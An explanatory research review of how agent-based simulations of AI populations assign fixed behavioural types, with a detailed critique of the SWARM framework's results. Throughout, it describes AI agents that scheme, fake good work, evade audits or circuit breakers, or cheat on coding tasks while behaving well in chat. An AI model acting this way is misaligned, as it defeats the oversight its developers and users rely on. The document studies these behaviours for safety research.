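# Fixed agent types in simulations of misaligned AI populations

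## What does it mean to give simulated AI agents fixed types?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation that computes a group outcome, such as how far an epidemic spreads or how much tax a government collects, from the actions of many individual agents. The modeller specifies how each agent behaves and lets the agents interact over many rounds. AI safety researchers have adopted the method because companies are deploying AI systems that act on their own and interact with one another, and a population of such systems may go wrong in ways that a test of any single system would miss. In a simulation, a researcher can fill a population with misbehaving agents and test a rule on them, such as random audits, before anyone has to rely on it.

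The simplest way to decide who is in a simulated population is to sort the agents into types. A type is a category to which the modeller assigns an agent, and it fixes how the agent behaves or what score it tries to maximise. A model's typology is its full list of types, and its mix is the share of the population that belongs to each type. *VISA* (2026), a protocol for describing agent-based models, works through a small example about civil unrest with two types. Citizens decide whether to rebel by weighing their grievance against the risk of arrest, while police officers patrol and arrest rebelling citizens within sight. The mix never changes during a run because arrested citizens go to jail but still count as part of the population.

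A typology much closer to those of AI safety comes from research on tax evasion. In *Income Tax Evasion Dynamics*, Pickhardt and Seibold (2011) simulated a million taxpayers of four types: selfish agents who evade, ethical agents who comply apart from occasional mistakes, copying agents who follow their neighbours, and random agents who are confused by tax law and comply or evade more or less by chance. Copying agents made up 35% of the population and random agents 15%, while the split between selfish and ethical agents in the remaining half varied.

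The mix of agents can greatly affect the results. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) describes 33,924 games in which seven populations of AI agents played under the same five rules. A rule that was safe for one population could be the least safe for another. However, a rule that targeted agents regressively was never the decisively safest option for any population in any of the 228 contexts.

### Honest, opportunistic and careless agents

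Most of the discussion below uses three types of agent, which are easiest to tell apart by how they respond to being checked. An honest agent does not violate the rules, whether or not anyone is checking. An opportunistic agent violates them when doing so benefits it. A careless agent violates them by mistake, at the same rate whether or not anyone is checking. A violation here means any breach of a rule, intended or not.

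An example population of 100 agents has 70 honest, 20 opportunistic and 10 careless members, and each does one task per round. The numbers in this example are arbitrary. In one task out of ten, an opportunist gets a chance to gain by breaking a rule. It earns 1 unit from the violation and is fined 5 units if auditors check the task, which they do with probability *p*. Cheating therefore benefits it on average when 1 > 5*p*, that is, when auditors check fewer than one task in five. A careless agent has nothing to gain but breaks a rule by mistake in one task out of ten.

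When auditors check 10% of tasks, an opportunist and a careless agent have the same average violation rate of 10%, so nobody could tell them apart from a tally of past violations. But they respond differently when someone tries to reduce the violations.

| Expected violations per round | 20 opportunists | 10 careless agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of 10% of tasks | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Audits of 30% of tasks | 0 | 1 | 1 |
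| Audits of 10%, plus a tool that halves slips | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Tripling the audits stops the opportunists but has no effect on the careless agents, who need better tools or simpler tasks. Which remedy is worth using therefore depends on the mix of types. With 10 opportunists and 20 careless agents, the starting total is still 3, but the extra audits reduce it only to 2, and the tool reduces it by the same amount.

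Research on road accidents makes a similar distinction. Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990), in *Errors and violations on the roads*, proposed that drivers' errors and violations may have different psychological origins and "demand different modes of remediation". In their questionnaires from 520 drivers, violations declined with age but errors did not. This is suggestive, though *Network models of driver behavior* points out that the original study offered the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and later work cited them as proved. When a modeller writes "careless" and "opportunistic" types into a program, the two mechanisms are separate by definition, but only for the simulated agents.

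### Scripted types and payoff types

The opportunist in the example compares a gain with an expected fine, but not every simulated opportunist does. A scripted type follows the same behaviour rule whatever the incentives, so a scripted opportunist might cheat in 10% of its tasks whether audits are light or heavy. A payoff type is defined by what the agent wants, and its behaviour changes with the incentives. If the 20 opportunists are scripted, tripling the audits leaves the total at 3 violations per round, and a researcher might report that audits do not deter violations, even though the script made deterrence impossible. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026), the paper behind the SWARM simulation framework, lists a similar limitation of its own.

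The word "type" covers both uses because the economist John Harsanyi, who brought types into game theory in 1967, let a type set an agent's payoffs as well as its strategy. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives each type two separate functions: a payoff function, which scores what happens, and a strategy function, which takes the history of the interaction so far and returns a probability for each available action. A modeller scripts a type by writing the strategy function directly, and defines a payoff type by writing the payoff function and letting the program work out a strategy that scores well.

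Economists have modelled selfish taxpayers both with and without a calculation of whether evasion is worth the risk. In the standard theory, a taxpayer who is indifferent to risk declares everything if the audit probability exceeds the tax rate divided by the penalty rate, and nothing if it is lower, which is the same threshold as the opportunist's. Pickhardt and Seibold's selfish agents make no such calculation. Their model comes from the physics of magnets. Each agent switches at random between complying and evading, with a built-in bias and some influence from its neighbours, and a selfish agent that is free to choose evades with a probability of at least 92% whatever the audit rate.

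Audits still reduced evasion in this model, through forced compliance rather than deterrence. With half the population selfish, auditing 20% of agents per period cut selfish evaders from about 48% of the population to 25%, and random evaders from about 8% to 5%. An evader who is caught must comply for the next four periods, then returns to its old bias. Selfish agents evade nearly all the time, so an audit is about twice as likely to catch them evading as it is to catch agents who evade half the time. That difference is enough to explain why audits reduced selfish agents' evasion by a larger proportion.

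Pickhardt and Seibold also showed that, with tax policy held constant, their magnet-like population could closely reproduce the evasion curve of an earlier model whose selfish agents did maximise a utility function. But two models that give the same results at one audit rate can give different results at another, and a safety researcher usually wants to know the effect of changing the rate.

### Six assumptions in a fixed typology

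A modeller who sorts 100 agents into three scripted types takes six things for granted.

1. The list is complete. It would not be if some agents broke rules because they judged the rules to be wrong, as some business firms do.
2. Types are discrete, with nothing in between. Agents could instead each have a price, so that one gives in at a gain of 3 units and another holds out until 10.
3. Members of a type are alike. One careless agent could be making half the errors of all ten.
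4. Types are permanent. An honest agent could take up cheating after its neighbours profit from it.
5. Behaviour does not respond to rules. Agents could cheat less under heavier audits, or learn which tasks the auditors skip.
6. Agents' types are independent of one another. If all 100 agents run on the same underlying AI model, a single flaw could make every one of them careless.

Payoff types drop the assumption that behaviour ignores the rules and keep the other five. The mathematics doesn't require those five either. In Albrecht and colleagues' framework, the space of types is infinite, and the modeller picks a finite set of points from it. The program can redraw types at every step from a joint distribution, so agents can change type and their types can be correlated. Fixed types are the special case in which one assignment has probability 1.

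One way to test the assumption that a list of types is complete is to let agents act first and sort them afterwards. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports on 154 AI agents that competed for a resource of limited capacity. Clustering their behaviour gave opportunistic (48%), aggressive (27%) and conservative (25%) profiles, but no honest or careless ones. A "steady" profile appeared in a baseline of random agents but never among the AI agents, so a modeller who chose types without observing agents could as easily have included a type that doesn't occur as left out one that does.

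*Preferences for Truthfulness* (Gibson, Tanner and Wagner, 2013) directly tested whether people fall into discrete types. Earlier data on lying had been compatible with just two types, people who never lie and people who lie whenever they prefer the result. In the experiment, 261 students each played a chief executive who could truthfully announce earnings of 31 cents a share or legally inflate them to 35. Honesty cost each student between nothing and 1.20 Swiss francs. If only the two types existed, the share telling the truth should have been the same at every cost above zero. Instead, it fell from 52% when honesty cost 0.30 francs to 21% when it cost 1.20. (It was 82% when honesty cost nothing.) The stakes were tiny, and the 21% who stayed honest at the highest cost may include some people who would never lie, so the data don't rule out that type. But they do show that many people fall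 between the two types and differ in how much money they will give up to tell the truth.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes populations of language models whose members adjust their opinions to the group. A small number of adversarial agents could tip such a population into a misaligned state that persisted after the manipulation stopped. The paper concerns opinions rather than violations, but a simulation with permanent agent types could not produce this result.

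Independence is the easiest assumption to overlook, because it doesn't affect the average number of agents of each type. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of being careless. If they are independent, the number of careless agents averages 10, with a standard deviation of 3, and exceeds 20 in fewer than one run in a thousand. If they share one model and are either all careless or all careful, the average is still 10, but all 100 are careless in one run in ten and none are in the others. A modeller who puts exactly 10 careless agents into every run will never see a run in which all 100 are careless.

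Real AI systems share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even across different companies and architectures. These exam results are more relevant to shared carelessness than to shared opportunism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that evidence of correlated failures in deployed multi-agent systems remains limited.

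In at least one theoretical model, the outcome depends on whether AI instances act independently. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) follows lineages of AI instances for which alignment is a disadvantage in normal generations and an advantage during shocks. If the instances choose their actions independently, a lineage can hedge by keeping some aligned and some self-directed, and this mix can persist. If all of them must act alike in each generation, the lineage's growth rate is a linear function of the probability of alignment. Growth is then highest at one end of the range, so selection favours full alignment or none, unless the two are exactly tied.

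### Why modellers use types anyway

One reason to give agents fixed types is that scripted agents take less computation than language models. A run of 100 agents over 1,000 rounds requires 100,000 decisions. An ordinary laptop can compute these quickly if the agents are scripted, but language-model agents would need 100,000 model calls. The researcher also has to repeat the run for every audit rate and every mix of agents.

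Fixed types also make results easier to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that in complex scenarios it is hard to tell whether an AI agent cooperates because it is disposed to or because it reasons too poorly to see how it could gain by betraying others. Researchers can tell with a scripted agent because its disposition is written in its code.

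Fixed types also let a researcher trace violations to their cause. If the researcher replaces only the 20 opportunists with honest agents, the total falls from 3 violations per round to 1, so the opportunists account for the other 2. In a model where agents copy their neighbours, the total might fall further, and the extra drop would measure how many violations the opportunists induce in other agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends a similar approach for real agents, isolating one property at a time to learn how it affects the group, but warns that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another.

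A short list of types also helps an overseer inside the simulation. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) explains that an observer who assigns a probability to each type and updates it on what an agent does can often identify the agent's type after a few observations, provided that the true type, or one close enough, is on the list. In the population of 100, with audits at 10%, the odds are two to one that an agent who commits a single violation is an opportunist. With audits at 30%, the opportunists have stopped, so the overseer would conclude with certainty that the violator is careless. An agent that broke the rule because it thought the rule was wrong would also be classed as careless, but a better tool would not change its conduct.

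## Which types do safety simulations use, and what do they conclude?

Computer scientists were sorting unreliable participants into types before anyone simulated populations of AI agents. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) wanted to build services that run across computers with many owners. In their model, altruistic nodes follow the protocol, rational nodes depart from it when that benefits them, and Byzantine nodes depart from it arbitrarily because they are broken, misconfigured or malicious.

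An altruistic node is a scripted type and a rational node is a payoff type. A Byzantine node is neither, because the model sets no limit on what it does. This category can include both broken and malicious machines because the designers want a proof that covers every possible departure from the protocol, whatever the reason for it. A simulation has to give each agent a particular behaviour, so a modeller who writes a "malicious" type picks one of the many behaviours such a proof would cover, and the result holds for that behaviour.

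Martin and Jung (2018), in *Rationality-proof consensus*, applied the same types to blockchains. They objected to designs that assume every non-malicious user will follow the protocol blindly. They advise designers to write down what rational users want and then prove that none of them gains by deviating alone. Designers then don't have to guess how these users behave, but the proof still depends on guessing correctly what they want.

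Evolutionary models of AI development use even fewer agent types. In the AI-race models of The Anh Han and co-authors, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them to move faster, and developers tend to copy whichever strategy does better. The strategies are fixed but the share of developers using each one changes, so researchers use these models to study which type takes over. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) applies this approach to two AI systems that compete for users in one community. One seeks the user's approval and pushes harm onto everyone else, while the other weighs the harm of each request and may modify or refuse it.

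Lewis-Sandy derives a critical level of adoption for conditions that favour the cautious system. The community drifts back to the approval-seeker if adoption is below that level, while above it the cautious system almost certainly takes over, and the takeover is permanent. If the cautious system's measure of harm doesn't match the community's values, the community is stuck with a system that makes it worse off. This outcome depends partly on the fixed types, since nobody in the model can correct that measure. Lewis-Sandy describes the approval-seeker as an extreme case that isolates one failure, not a description of any deployed system.

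### Types of motive

In alignment research, a type usually describes an AI system's goals. Cotra (2021), in a guest post on the blog Cold Takes, compares training a powerful model to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. The candidates include saints, who want to help; sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and schemers, who want the company for their own ends. All of them may do equally well in any test the child can design. Cotra also reports that people who are more optimistic about alignment find the analogy too anthropomorphic, because a model may act largely out of habit or have goals that apply only in one context.

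Types like these are awkward to script because a simulated schemer that behaves like a saint under observation needs a rule for when to stop doing so, and the result can depend heavily on that rule.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, predict an AI's motives from how it is trained. Training strengthens whatever patterns inside a model lead to rewarded behaviour, so Mallen and Shlegeris expect motives that cause their own selection. Fitness-seekers qualify because they pursue reward itself, or something close to it. Schemers qualify because they have a distant goal and need to emerge from training with influence to reach it. A "kludge" of narrower motives can do equally well if together they earn full reward, for example by having one motive for each kind of test the developers use.

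A kludge doesn't fit a typology of agents because it behaves like different types in different settings. Mallen and Shlegeris cite an experimental model from Anthropic researchers that cheats on coding tasks but behaves well in chat. In the population of 100, it would be an opportunist on some tasks and honest on others. Even scheming can depend on context. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus schemed for animal welfare in some settings and for long-run harmlessness in others, and rarely schemed in general. *What goals will AIs have?*, another list of possible AI goals, includes a category for systems aligned in some ways and not in others.

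Varied training favours one general motive over a kludge of several narrower ones, because a kludge does badly in a new setting for which it has no suitable motive. An agent with one general motive is closer to a member of a single type. If developers reuse a handful of reward functions, a kludge may perform well enough. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that their model may not help if chance events early in training decide which motives take hold, or if advanced AI systems deliberately shape their successors. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

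### Two simulations with seven archetypes

Recent simulations of AI populations have longer lists of types, but sort agents by behaviour. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) tested a voting protocol for deciding which contributions a shared knowledge base should accept. Each of the 100 agents was honest, lazy, malicious, broken, strategic, sycophantic or adaptive. Johnson measured precision, the share of accepted contributions that deserved acceptance. Under moderate adversity, precision was 0.826 with the protocol and 0.791 with a simple majority vote. In a more hostile population, the figures were 0.807 and 0.740. But in benign conditions precision was slightly lower with the protocol, so whether it is worth using depends on the mix of agents.

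Sealed voting, in which agents commit to a vote before they see anyone else's, was the most useful part of the protocol and added 8.2 to 8.6 percentage points of precision. Sealed votes help when some agents would otherwise copy others. Johnson included sycophants in the population, so the size of the benefit probably depends on how many there were. The protocol also includes escalating sanctions, but nothing in the simulation triggered them, so their effect is unknown.

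Aiersilan and Savitt's SWARM framework also has seven archetypes. Honest agents try to complete their tasks, and their progress on each task is a random draw centred on 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. Opportunistic agents pursue immediate payoff. Their progress centres on 0.4, varies much more, and comes with more rework. Deceptive agents make almost no real progress but look good on other measures. Adversarial agents try to do as much harm as possible. Cautious agents deal only with partners that have a clean record, and some copy their partner's last action.

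The other two archetypes try to evade enforcement. An adaptive adversary temporarily behaves better after a penalty, and a threshold dancer stays just within a limit.

The documentation published with the software, SWARM's *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems*, describes deceptive agents differently, as agents that build trust through honest behaviour and then exploit it. Closer checks by an overseer might catch an agent that fakes good work from the start, but they would reveal nothing about an agent whose early work really is good. The same type name can therefore refer to different behaviour even within one project.

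### How SWARM scores an interaction

SWARM's agents interact in pairs. The program gives each interaction a score *v* between −1 and 1, which combines task progress with signals about rework, outside checks and the partner's engagement:

*v* = 0.4 × progress + 0.2 × rework + 0.2 × checks + 0.2 × engagement

The rework signal is 1 if the task needed no rework, −0.4 after one round of it and −0.82 after two. The checks signal is 1 for a clean result and falls with each rejection by a verifier or flag for misusing a tool. An S-shaped function then turns the score into a "soft label" *p*, which stands for the probability that the interaction was beneficial:

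*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*kv*)), with *k* = 2

With these settings, a perfect score gives a label of only 0.88, and the worst possible score gives 0.12. The following examples apply the formulas to a typical interaction for each of three archetypes, assuming every check is clean.

| Agent | Progress | Rounds of rework | Engagement | Score *v* | Label *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
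| Opportunistic | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Deceptive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Aiersilan and Savitt chose soft labels because classifying interactions as simply safe or unsafe loses information. If an interaction has a 60% chance of being beneficial, calling it "safe" hides a 40% risk. The labels are continuous, but the agents are still divided into types. An honest agent's results vary randomly from task to task, but all honest agents draw from the same distribution, so none is reliably better than another.

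The framework's main safety measure is toxicity, the average of 1 − *p* over all accepted interactions, which estimates harm from visible signals. In the example above, the deceptive agent accomplishes nothing but contributes less toxicity (0.23) than the opportunist (0.36), which does some useful work. A low toxicity figure can therefore mean that the agents did little harm or that they hid it well.

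Labels also determine payoffs. An interaction's expected surplus is *S* = *p* × *s*⁺ − (1 − *p*) × *s*⁻, where *s*⁺ is the gain from a good outcome and *s*⁻ the loss from a bad one. Its expected harm to others is *E* = (1 − *p*) × *h*, where *h* is the size of the harm. The two parties *a* and *b* then receive:

π_a = θ*S* − τ − *c*_a − ρ_a*E* + *w* × *r*_a

π_b = (1 − θ)*S* + τ − *c*_b − ρ_b*E* + *w* × *r*_b

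Here θ is the first party's share of the surplus (half, in every scenario) and τ is a payment from one party to the other. Each party also bears governance costs *c*, such as taxes and fines, and gets a bonus for its reputation *r*, weighted by *w*. The share of the harm that a party is charged for under the rules is ρ. At ρ = 0, agents ignore harm to others because they are not charged for any of it.

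### Seven scenarios and five seeds

In the table below, a transaction tax takes a cut of each transfer. A circuit breaker temporarily freezes an agent when its running toxicity passes a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. Audits check interactions at random and penalise violations. Reputations also decay over time in every scenario except the baseline.

| Scenario | Population | Tax | Breaker threshold | Audit rate |
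|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 honest, 1 opportunistic, 1 deceptive | None | None | None |
| Strict governance | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 deceptive, 1 adversarial | 10% | 0.35 | 25% |
| Adaptive governance | 4 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 adversarial | 5% | 0.70 | 10% |
| Adversarial red team | 4 honest, 2 adversarial, 2 adaptive adversarial | 5% | 0.60 | 15% |
| Misalignment sweep | 4 honest, 2 opportunistic, 2 adversarial, 1 deceptive, 1 cautious | 5% | 0.70 | 10% |
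| Threshold dancer | 2 honest, 3 cautious reciprocators, 3 threshold dancers | 5% | 0.80 | 10% |
| Collusion detection | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 3 adversarial | 5% | 0.60 | None |

Aiersilan and Savitt ran each scenario with five random seeds. A seed is the number that determines the program's random draws, so runs with different seeds have the same agents and rules but differ by chance. The spread between seeds shows how much chance affects the results, but not how the results would change with other agent types.

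No two scenarios have the same population, so comparing two scenarios can't isolate the effect of a rule. The populations are also small. According to SWARM's documentation, the simulated economy starts to collapse at an adversarial share somewhere between 37.5% and 50%. In a population of eight, those shares correspond to three and four adversarial agents.

The red-team scenario has four, and it did collapse. After an early phase of exploitation, interactions stopped. Toxicity was still 0.308, close to the baseline's 0.300, because it is measured only over interactions that took place. The collapse did lower welfare, the agents' total payoff, which was 110 compared with 181 in the baseline.

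### Charging agents for the harm they do

Aiersilan and Savitt tested whether making agents pay for the harm they impose on others, a policy economists often recommend, reduces that harm. They raised ρ, which controls how much agents pay, from 0 to 1. Toxicity was 0.3150 at every value, with the same standard deviation across seeds, while welfare fell from 262.14 to −67.51.

All six reported welfare figures lie within 0.01 of the straight line 262.14 − 329.65ρ. The payoff equations imply this close a fit if no agent changes its behaviour. The parameter ρ appears in those equations but not in the scripts that generate the agents' actions. Each seed therefore produced the same interactions with the same labels whatever the charge, and a higher charge only made the program subtract a larger multiple of the same total harm. Because no agent could respond to the charge, the experiment could not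 have shown that charging for harm makes agents safer.

The drop in welfare also depends on how the equations count harm to others. The harm is just as large at ρ = 0 as at ρ = 1, but welfare leaves it out at ρ = 0 and includes more of it as ρ rises. The equations subtract harm from both parties' welfare, so when each bears the share ρ, the total deduction is 2ρ*E*. This counts the harm exactly once at ρ = 0.5, where welfare is still 97, and twice at ρ = 1.

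The numbers support this reading. With *h* = 2 and toxicity of 0.315, the slope of the line implies about 262 accepted interactions if both parties pay. Under the payoffs used in the scenarios where *h* = 2, these interactions would produce a total surplus of about 276, which is close to the reported welfare of 262 before any charge. If only one party paid, there would have to be twice as many interactions, with a surplus of about 552. Aiersilan and Savitt's conclusion that full internalisation makes the system unsustainable therefore probably applies to a charge of twice the harm.

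They recognise that the agents' inability to respond drives the result. In companion runs, they combined the charge with an acceptance threshold that adapts over time. At ρ = 1, toxicity fell by 34% and welfare rose by 137% compared with a fixed threshold. They also report that welfare recovered substantially when agents could learn to improve their work after a rejection. A higher threshold can lower toxicity by screening out bad interactions even if every agent behaves as before, whereas learning changes how the agents behave.

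The economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this point in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. Forecasters at the time used estimates of how people had behaved under past policies to predict the effects of new ones. Lucas objected that people choose their behaviour partly in response to policy, so a new policy can change the patterns the forecast relies on. Simulations with scripted types have the same weakness, because the types' behaviour stays fixed when the modeller changes the rules. SWARM's evasive archetypes are only a partial exception. They react to being frozen or to the freeze threshold, in ways the programmer chose in advance, but they don't react to ρ.

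Payoff types are the usual remedy, but they aren't always more realistic. Johnson points out that many AI agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent penalised in one round may have no record of the penalty in the next. Such an agent would not learn from fines, so a script that doesn't respond to them could describe it well. But its developer could still see the fines and retrain or replace it. Whether a scripted type is a fair approximation may therefore depend on how long a period the simulation is meant to cover.

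### Does strict governance cost 40% of welfare?

Aiersilan and Savitt's best-known result is that strict governance reduces welfare by over 40% without improving safety. Welfare was 181.38 in the ungoverned baseline and 108.50 in the strict scenario, while toxicity was 0.300 in both.

But the strict scenario also has an additional opportunist and an adversarial agent, and its payoffs are different. A good outcome adds 2.5 instead of 2, a bad one subtracts 1.5 instead of 1, and the harm to others is 3 instead of 2. The strict rules therefore applied to a worse population. If toxicity still stayed at the baseline's level, the rules may have kept it there.

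A fairer test would keep the population constant and change only the rules. The paper contains most of what is needed for this. Aiersilan and Savitt varied four levers one at a time, apparently in the strict scenario, since three of the four sets of results include that scenario's exact welfare figure of 108.50.

| Change to the strict rules | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2996 | 108.50 |
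| Breaker threshold raised from 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.3265 | 146.99 |
| No transaction tax | 0.2936 | 136.15 |
| No reputation decay | 0.2922 | 117.72 |
| No audits | 0.2985 | 111.89 |

Compared with the looser setting, the strict circuit breaker reduces welfare by about a quarter and toxicity by 8%. The drop in toxicity is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The tax and reputation decay also reduce welfare, but toxicity is slightly higher with them than without.

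If the four effects added up, relaxing all the rules at once would bring welfare to about 187 and toxicity to about 0.312. They may not add up, since a frozen agent pays no tax, for example. By this rough estimate, though, the strict rules reduce welfare by about 42%, so the headline figure may be nearly right by coincidence. The claim that the rules don't improve safety is less well supported, because one of them makes the population safer and the others only partly cancel its effect.

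The best breaker threshold also depends on the archetypes. Of the five settings tested, 0.35 gave the lowest toxicity. It lies between the toxicity of a typical honest interaction (0.19) and a typical opportunistic one (0.36) in the worked examples. At 0.20, the breaker probably freezes many honest agents too, which would explain why welfare fell to 38 and toxicity rose to 0.335. The best setting could be different for a population with other archetypes, or with honest agents of uneven ability.

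Raising the audit rate from 0 to 50% barely changed toxicity, which went from 0.2985 to 0.2998. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that deterrence may already be saturated at low audit rates or that the penalties are too weak. Saturation can't explain the result, because toxicity was just as low with no audits. Weak penalties could explain it only if the agents took penalties into account, which they largely don't.

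Aiersilan and Savitt propose that reputation decay demotivates cooperative agents that rely on the trust they have built up, but scripted agents have no motivation to lose. A simpler explanation for the lower welfare is that reputation is a term in the payoff equations, so eroding it directly reduces payoffs. If agents use reputation to decide whom to deal with, their caution may explain the small rise in toxicity.

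### The purity paradox

The project's home page, also titled *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, reports that populations with only 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than entirely honest ones. The page calls this the purity paradox and describes it as a measurement artifact that disappears once ρ reaches 0.5. If so, the result does not show that a society of AI agents does better when most of them are dishonest.

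The payoff equations show how such an artifact can arise. With the baseline payoffs, an interaction adds to the parties' surplus if *p* is above one third, but when harm to others is counted in full, it adds value only if *p* is above 0.6. An interaction with *p* between these thresholds raises measured welfare at ρ = 0 while making the world worse off. A low-quality interaction produces less surplus than a high-quality one, so a dishonest population can produce more total surplus than an honest one only by interacting more.

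Suppose an honest population has 100 interactions with *p* = 0.8, and a mostly dishonest one has 200 with *p* = 0.6. The mostly dishonest population does better on surplus alone, with 160 compared to 140, but it causes harm of 160, compared to 40 for the honest one. Subtracting harm from surplus leaves 100 for the honest population and 0 for the mostly dishonest one.

This also explains why the paradox would disappear at ρ = 0.5, where two parties each pay for half the harm and together cover all of it. The project page calls ρ ≥ 0.5 full externality pricing and reports that honesty then leads by 43%.

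The same problem affects the threshold-dancer scenario. Its welfare of 354.80 was the highest of the seven scenarios and nearly double the baseline's, but its toxicity was elevated, at 0.353, and it failed the researchers' success criteria in every run. Subtracting the estimated harm, leaving aside taxes and reputation, would reduce its welfare to about 89 and the baseline's to about 82, so nearly all of its apparent advantage comes from not counting harm.

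The purity paradox comes from the definition of welfare, so better archetypes would not remove it. A modeller who varies only the mix of types could easily mistake it for a finding about honest and dishonest agents.

### Language models and stated limitations

Aiersilan and Savitt also tested language models in the framework. Agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, received nearly the same payoffs as scripted agents (0.544 versus 0.551) but made eight times as many proposals. The similar payoffs show that the scoring system can handle language models, but not that the models would respond to a tax or a circuit breaker as the scripts do. A difference in activity that large would also affect any total, including welfare.

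In 54 episodes with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, instructions to behave badly had no statistically significant effect in any of 19 comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned down about 73 of 80 trades in a market that contained deceptive agents. All of these models date from 2024. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that limited budgets kept the samples small, so the Claude result is weak evidence that the instructions had no effect.

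Another companion experiment followed a simulated agent that kept optimising itself to cut costs. Over 579 interactions, it lowered them by 98% while the quality of its work declined. It still passed every yes-or-no test, but the continuous measures detected the decline. This is good evidence for soft labels, and no fixed type would describe the agent for the whole run.

Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge most of the framework's weaknesses. Nobody has calibrated the soft labels against human judgements, so a label of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of a good outcome. The rules for accepting an interaction are simplified. In the main experiments, most agents treat taxes, freezes and audits as accounting entries and can't adapt to them. All seven scenarios also use a fixed list of fully observable types, whereas a real population would include unknown types and unfamiliar behaviour.

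Their sensitivity check is narrower. They vary the weight of task progress in the score and compare the average labels of honest and adversarial agents.

| Weight on task progress | Honest agents | Adversarial agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (all signals equal) | 0.681 | 0.150 |
| 0.40 (default) | 0.742 | 0.098 |
| 0.80 | 0.865 | 0.034 |

Honest agents do much better in every row, and Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that the ranking of interactions is robust. But the published formula with *k* = 2 cannot produce a label below 0.12, so at least the two lowest figures must come from a different calibration.

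The check also leaves out deceptive agents, the archetype for which the weights matter most. In the worked example, equal weights give the deceptive agent a label of 0.82 and the honest agent 0.80. A weight of 0.80 on progress reverses their order, giving the deceptive agent 0.60 and the honest agent 0.81.

None of this tests the typology itself. Aiersilan and Savitt could, for example, have split the opportunists into bolder and more timid ones, or given each honest agent its own average level of progress, and then checked whether 0.35 was still the best threshold for the circuit breaker.

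## What does economics mean by a type?

In SWARM and the other simulations above, an agent's type describes what it does or what it wants. Economists also include what the agent believes, especially about the other agents. In economics, two opportunists who want the same thing are different types if one expects heavy audits and the other expects none.

Harsanyi introduced this definition to analyze games whose players don't know one another's payoffs, which game theorists in the 1960s had hardly studied. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) gives the example of two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it thinks firm 2's costs are, because these affect what firm 2 will charge. But firm 2's price also depends on what it thinks firm 1's costs are, so firm 1 needs a belief about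 that belief, and so on without end. Harsanyi called this an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" and blamed it for the lack of progress on such games.

Each level of the regress is more complicated than the last. A first-order belief is a probability distribution over the other firm's possible payoffs, and a second-order belief is a probability distribution over such distributions. The number of beliefs also grows quickly with the number of players. In a population of 100, each agent needs 99 first-order beliefs and 9,801 second-order beliefs.

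Harsanyi replaced the regress with an imaginary lottery. Before the game starts, the lottery draws each firm's costs and how much it learns about its rival. Both firms know the odds, but each sees only its own draw, which determines its type. A firm can use its own draw and the odds to work out how likely each of its rival's types is. Each of those types has its own beliefs, so the firm can also work out its second-order beliefs, and those of any higher order. Its type is therefore a single label for the endless list of beliefs.

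### A type space with two players

Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Strategic Type Spaces*, give a compact version of the formal definition. Let *K* be the set of possible states, which settle everyone's payoffs. A type space gives each player *i* a set of types *T*_i and a function

π_i : *T*_i → Δ(*K* × *T*_−i)

Here *T*_−i is the set of combinations of the other players' types, and Δ means "probability distributions over". The function assigns each type a joint belief about the state and the other players' types. A type's first-order belief in a state *k* is the sum of the probabilities it gives to every pairing of *k* with a combination of the other players' types. Its second-order belief is found by replacing each of the other players' types with that type's first-order belief and adding up the probabilities again.

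As an example, take one agent and one overseer. The agent is opportunistic or honest, and this is the state. The overseer is alert if it has seen a warning sign and relaxed if it hasn't. Warning signs are more common with opportunists but also occur with honest agents. Both players know how often each combination occurs:

| Out of 100 pairings | Alert overseer | Relaxed overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic agent | 15 | 5 |
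| Honest agent | 35 | 45 |

The first column has 50 pairings with an alert overseer, and 15 of them involve an opportunist, so an alert overseer's first-order belief is that there is a 30% chance the agent is an opportunist. For a relaxed overseer, the figure is 10%. The agent already knows its own motive, so its interesting beliefs start at the second order, with the overseer's estimate. An opportunist thinks there is a 75% chance that this estimate is 30% and a 25% chance that it is 10%. For an honest agent, the chances are about 44% and 56%. At the third order, an alert overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that it faces an agent who is 75% sure the overseer's estimate is 30%.

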